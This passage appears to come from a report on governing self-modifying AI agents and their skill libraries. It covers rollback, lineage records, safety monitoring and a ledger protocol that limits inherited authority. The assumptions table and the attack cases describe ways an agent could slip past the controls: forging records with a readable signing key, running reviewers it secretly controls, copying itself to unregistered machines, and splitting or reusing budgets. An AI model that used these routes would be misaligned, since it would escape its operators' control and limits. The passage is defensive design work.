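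A skill can also lose content while staying in the library. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) examines skills that agents had rewritten thirty times. Restoring everything the rewrites had removed recovered 10.2 points of the lost pass rate. Restoring only the removed material that was missing from ten skills the model wrote by itself recovered 8.8 points, so rewriting tends to remove what the model wouldn't have thought of on its own. A warning about how one company uses its folders is likely to be such material, although the experiment measured pass rates, not whether warnings survived.

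Even a well-founded edit to a skill can weaken what an earlier edit added. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill in which one edit recorded how to calculate a tiered bonus. A later edit fixed a real failure but weakened that calculation. Keeping old versions makes it possible to repair such losses if someone notices them.

### What safety monitoring would add

Zhang and colleagues' log and Yu and colleagues' tests measure performance, so neither would detect the Git hook that leaks passwords. An agent could also become less careful while keeping all its old abilities. In their survey of threats, Lin and colleagues call for safety monitoring that continues as an agent changes.

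Such monitoring would record a skill's harmful effects in every real use, as well as in replays. It would also repeat a fixed set of safety tasks after every change of model or tools and compare the results with the original results.

Withdrawing a skill for poor usefulness can wait until its results have been averaged, but one leaked password should be enough to suspend it while someone investigates. Suspension can reduce the number of tasks completed, as SafeEvolve's retirement step did, but the skill can return after a review.

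The interval between checks limits how quickly anyone can respond. A script that runs 50 times a day will run 350 times between weekly checks. If a change in folder names makes 1% of those runs harmful, an average of 3.5 harmful runs will occur before the next check. A check triggered by the change would be faster, but only if the system has a record that the script depends on folder names.

### Four ways to undo a mistake

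People use "rollback" loosely for several operations that undo different things.

| Operation | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling a skill | Later tasks no longer retrieve it | Copies of it, skills that call it, scheduled jobs |
| Restoring an earlier library | Every skill returns to its state on a chosen date | Credentials, spent money, effects outside the library |
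| Revoking authority | The agent or skill can no longer take protected actions | The skill itself and everything it has already done |
| Repairing effects | The files, accounts or people that the skill affected | The skill and the permissions that allowed the harm |

After a serious incident, it usually makes sense to revoke authority first, because this can stop further harm before anyone knows which file is at fault. Restoring an earlier library is the least selective of the four options, because it discards every good skill saved since the chosen date. It can also bring back skills withdrawn since then, because the old copy still contains them, so the list of withdrawn skills has to be kept outside the copies.

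Zhou and colleagues point out that rolling back a library has to restore its search indexes, links between dependent components and saved presets, as well as the visible text or code. Otherwise the agent may look up a skill that no longer exists or miss one that does. They cite DeepSeek Harness, an agent framework built from replaceable plugins, which can unload a plugin and undo its changes to the running system. This works for changes inside the framework because the framework can record how to reverse them.

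### When B copies A and C calls B

Suppose skill A is the disk-clearing script. The agent later needs to clear old files from folders named "reports", so it copies A's code into a new skill, B, and changes the folder name. For the weekly release, it then saves C, a written procedure that starts by running B. Months later, someone discovers that A has deleted the only copy of a colleague's results, and removes A from the library.

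B still works because it has its own copy of A's code. B also relies on A's assumption that nobody needs an old file, and C runs B every week. A search for A's name or hash finds neither B nor C. According to Zhou and colleagues, copies derived from a harmful skill can survive the removal of the original, and removing the original may recover only part of the loss.

Saved notes can also preserve the fault. When SpatialCraft's system removes a skill, it keeps the skill's lessons by design and makes them available to all tasks. This is sensible if the skill was merely unhelpful, but if it was harmful, a note such as "files over thirty days old are safe to delete" could lead the agent to write A again. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark of agents that build skills over a series of tasks, likewise found that incorrect early skills can keep lowering performance on later tasks.

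Deleting B as well would break C, and an agent that finds B missing may simply write a replacement. B might also be harmless, if the "reports" folders hold only files that the system can generate again. A more careful withdrawal would go as follows:

1. Suspend A, B and C, and cancel any scheduled jobs and credentials that they use.
2. Identify the fault in A, which is that it treats a file's age as proof that nobody needs the file, and check whether B does the same in a setting where it matters.
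3. Repair or retire B, then test C with whatever replaces it.
4. Search the logs for every run of A and B, and check what they deleted.
5. Correct any saved notes that repeat the fault, and add a test that would catch it in a new skill.

### What the lineage has to record

Each of these steps needs information that someone must have saved before the incident.

| Question after the incident | Record that answers it |
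|---|---|
| Which skills may share A's fault? | The parents of each skill, and the skills the agent had loaded when it wrote it |
| Which work depends on those skills? | The skills that each procedure calls, with their versions |
| What did the skills do? | Each run, with the version, the model and the files or services affected |
| What can they still do? | Current credentials, scheduled jobs and approvals |
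| Why did the checks miss the fault? | The tests, reviewers and evidence behind each admission |

*SkillForge* (2026) provides a partial example. When its system retires a skill, it keeps the skill's content, its score and status history, the names of its parent and sibling skills, and a description of its main flaw. Someone investigating skill A would also need to find the skills descended from it, such as B, and the skills that call those descendants, such as C.

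An agent might not state which skills it copied from, so the harness can log every skill in the model's input when the model writes a new one. This would catch undeclared copying, but the log can also include skills the model didn't copy. EvoSkill always loads every active skill, so each new skill would look like a possible descendant of all the others. Comparing the code would narrow the list, though comparison works less well if the model has reworded a written procedure.

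### Successors that share a budget

Copying can spread authority as well as faults. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) considers an agent that may spend 100 units and run one process at a time. It produces two modified versions of itself, and each passes review. If both inherit the original's permissions, together they can spend 200 units and run two processes at once. Neither exceeds its own fixed limits, so checking them separately doesn't reveal that their combined authority is double the original's.

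Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that treats each version, or generation, as a separate party with its own identity. A ledger outside the agents' control records what each generation has spent and may still spend. For all generations descended from one original grant, the ledger enforces

spent by all generations + left to active generations ≤ original grant.

If the original agent spends 25 of its 100 units before splitting, its successors have 75 to share, perhaps 40 for one and 35 for the other. The original loses its authority in the same step that activates the successors, because a crash between two separate steps could leave both the old and new versions able to act.

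Revoking a generation also blocks its descendants. Each generation's record contains the identifiers of all its ancestors. To revoke an ancestor, the ledger adds its identifier to a permanent list. A broker checks every protected action and refuses any new one from a generation whose record contains a listed identifier. A descendant that was offline during the revocation may still hold its old credential but can't use it. Ordinary replacement retires a parent without affecting its children.

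When an operator restores an old version, the ledger gives it a new identity, even if its files are unchanged. The restored version needs fresh evidence and can receive only the resources the current version has left. In one of Zhu and Wang's tests, a generation had used 90 of its 100 tokens, so its successor could use only the remaining ten. Restoring an earlier copy of the agent doesn't make the 90 used tokens available again.

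A restored version gets its authority from the active one. If the operator revokes the active version's authority before restoring an earlier version, the restored version needs a new grant from an independent source. The protocol also doesn't include a check of a version's contents, so an operator could follow every rule and restore a library that still includes skill A.

The ledger looks up who controls the certifier and who controls the candidate's proposer. If they are the same, it rejects the certificate because the evidence isn't independent. An agent that ran ten reviewer accounts therefore couldn't use them to certify its own candidates. This check depends on an accurate register of who controls each certifier and proposer, since the ledger can't detect a connection that nobody has declared.

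In the prototype, each generation's identity includes a hash of its skills and their dependencies. If the protocol were applied to a skill library, every saved skill would therefore create a new generation that needs independent certification, the same problem as with hashing an agent's whole state. Collecting candidate skills and certifying them together, perhaps once a week, would be more practical.

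### Ten assumptions and 32 decisions

Zhu and Wang prove their results under ten assumptions. The failures in this table are illustrations.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The broker checks every protected action | A script opens its own network connection |
| The agent can't forge identities or records | The agent can read the signing key |
| Retired versions, revocations and past spending stay on record | Someone restores the ledger from an old backup |
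| Every version after the first has one registered parent | Someone copies the agent to an unregistered machine |
| The description of an action keeps every detail that affects permission | The broker records "send file" but not whose data the file contains |
| Handovers and budget changes happen completely or not at all | A crash leaves two versions active |
| Independent certifiers really are independent | The agent controls two reviewers listed as separate |
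| Successors receive no more than their predecessor had left | Each successor gets the full original budget |
| Every handover and protected action checks for revoked ancestors | A service accepts an old permission it has stored |
| Repeating an identical request has no further effect | A retried payment goes through twice |

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 32 decisions with answers fixed in advance. Twenty-four cover proposed changes to six parts of an agent, including its code, its skills and the model it uses. For each part, one change rewrites it safely, one narrows its authority, one expands its authority and one weakens a control. The other eight cover two legitimate successions and six attacks, such as splitting a budget between siblings or restoring an old version to reuse its authority. The prototype should allow 14 of the 32 and deny 18.

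They also wrote simplified versions of four other rules for comparison:

| Rule | Correct decisions (of 32) | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep authority while the session lasts | 14 | Allowed all 18 violations |
| Cancel authority after any change | 18 | Blocked all 14 legitimate changes |
| Check each successor against a ceiling | 29 | Missed a budget copied between siblings and two misuses of inherited authority |
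| Cancel authority along the chain of delegation | 23 | Missed nine cases, including weakened controls and rollback |
| Full protocol | 32 | None |

The perfect score shows that the prototype follows the rules its developers wrote. Zhu and Wang also chose the cases and labelled each change as safe or unsafe, so the evaluation doesn't test whether anyone could recognise a dangerous skill. The full protocol's advantage over a ceiling for each successor comes from three cases of the kind it was designed to handle, and the test doesn't measure how often such cases would arise in practice.

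Two small tests were also encouraging. Zhu and Wang stopped the program at 16 points during a handover, and it always recovered with exactly one active version. A separately written checker rejected all 28 records that they had altered to hide a violation.

The prototype doesn't verify callers' identities or check digital signatures, so the assumption about forgery remains untested. The researchers also tried the protocol with the Darwin Gödel Machine, but they only used its editing tool to make one prepared change and didn't test its open-ended self-improvement. Every version has a single parent, whereas a saved skill may combine code from several others.

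### What no rollback can undo

Zhu and Wang's protocol blocks new actions after a revocation but leaves completed ones as they are. Disabling a skill that has emailed payroll data to a stranger doesn't remove the message from the stranger's inbox. A refund is a second payment that may need someone else's cooperation, and it doesn't undo what happened while the money was missing. Changing a leaked password stops further use of it but doesn't recover what someone has already copied, and a backup restores only the files it contains.

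Anything that withdrawal can't repair has to count when deciding on admission. A rough estimate is

expected lasting loss = *p* × *n* × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that one use does harm, *n* is the number of uses before someone withdraws the skill, and *L* is the loss that remains after repairs. Suppose two scripts each do harm in 0.1% of uses and run 200 times before withdrawal. The expected number of harmful uses is 0.2 for each. If one script formats tables, *L* may be a few minutes spent running it again. If the other is the disk script and *L* is six months of work, the expected loss is 1.2 months. An average of this kind can still understate the problem for an organisation that couldn't absorb the loss even once.

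Monitoring reduces *n*, and backups, where they exist, reduce *L*. Easy rollback is therefore a good reason to accept weaker evidence for the table script, but not for a skill that sends private data or money, because the first harmful use may do irreparable damage before any monitor reacts. Before its first real use, that skill should meet the standard its operator would set if withdrawal were impossible.

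Changing what the skill does may be easier than gathering that much evidence. The disk script could move old files to a holding folder for 60 days before deleting them. An email skill could wait ten minutes before sending, and a payment skill could prepare transfers for a person to release. These delays let someone cancel a mistake, but only if they check before the action goes through.
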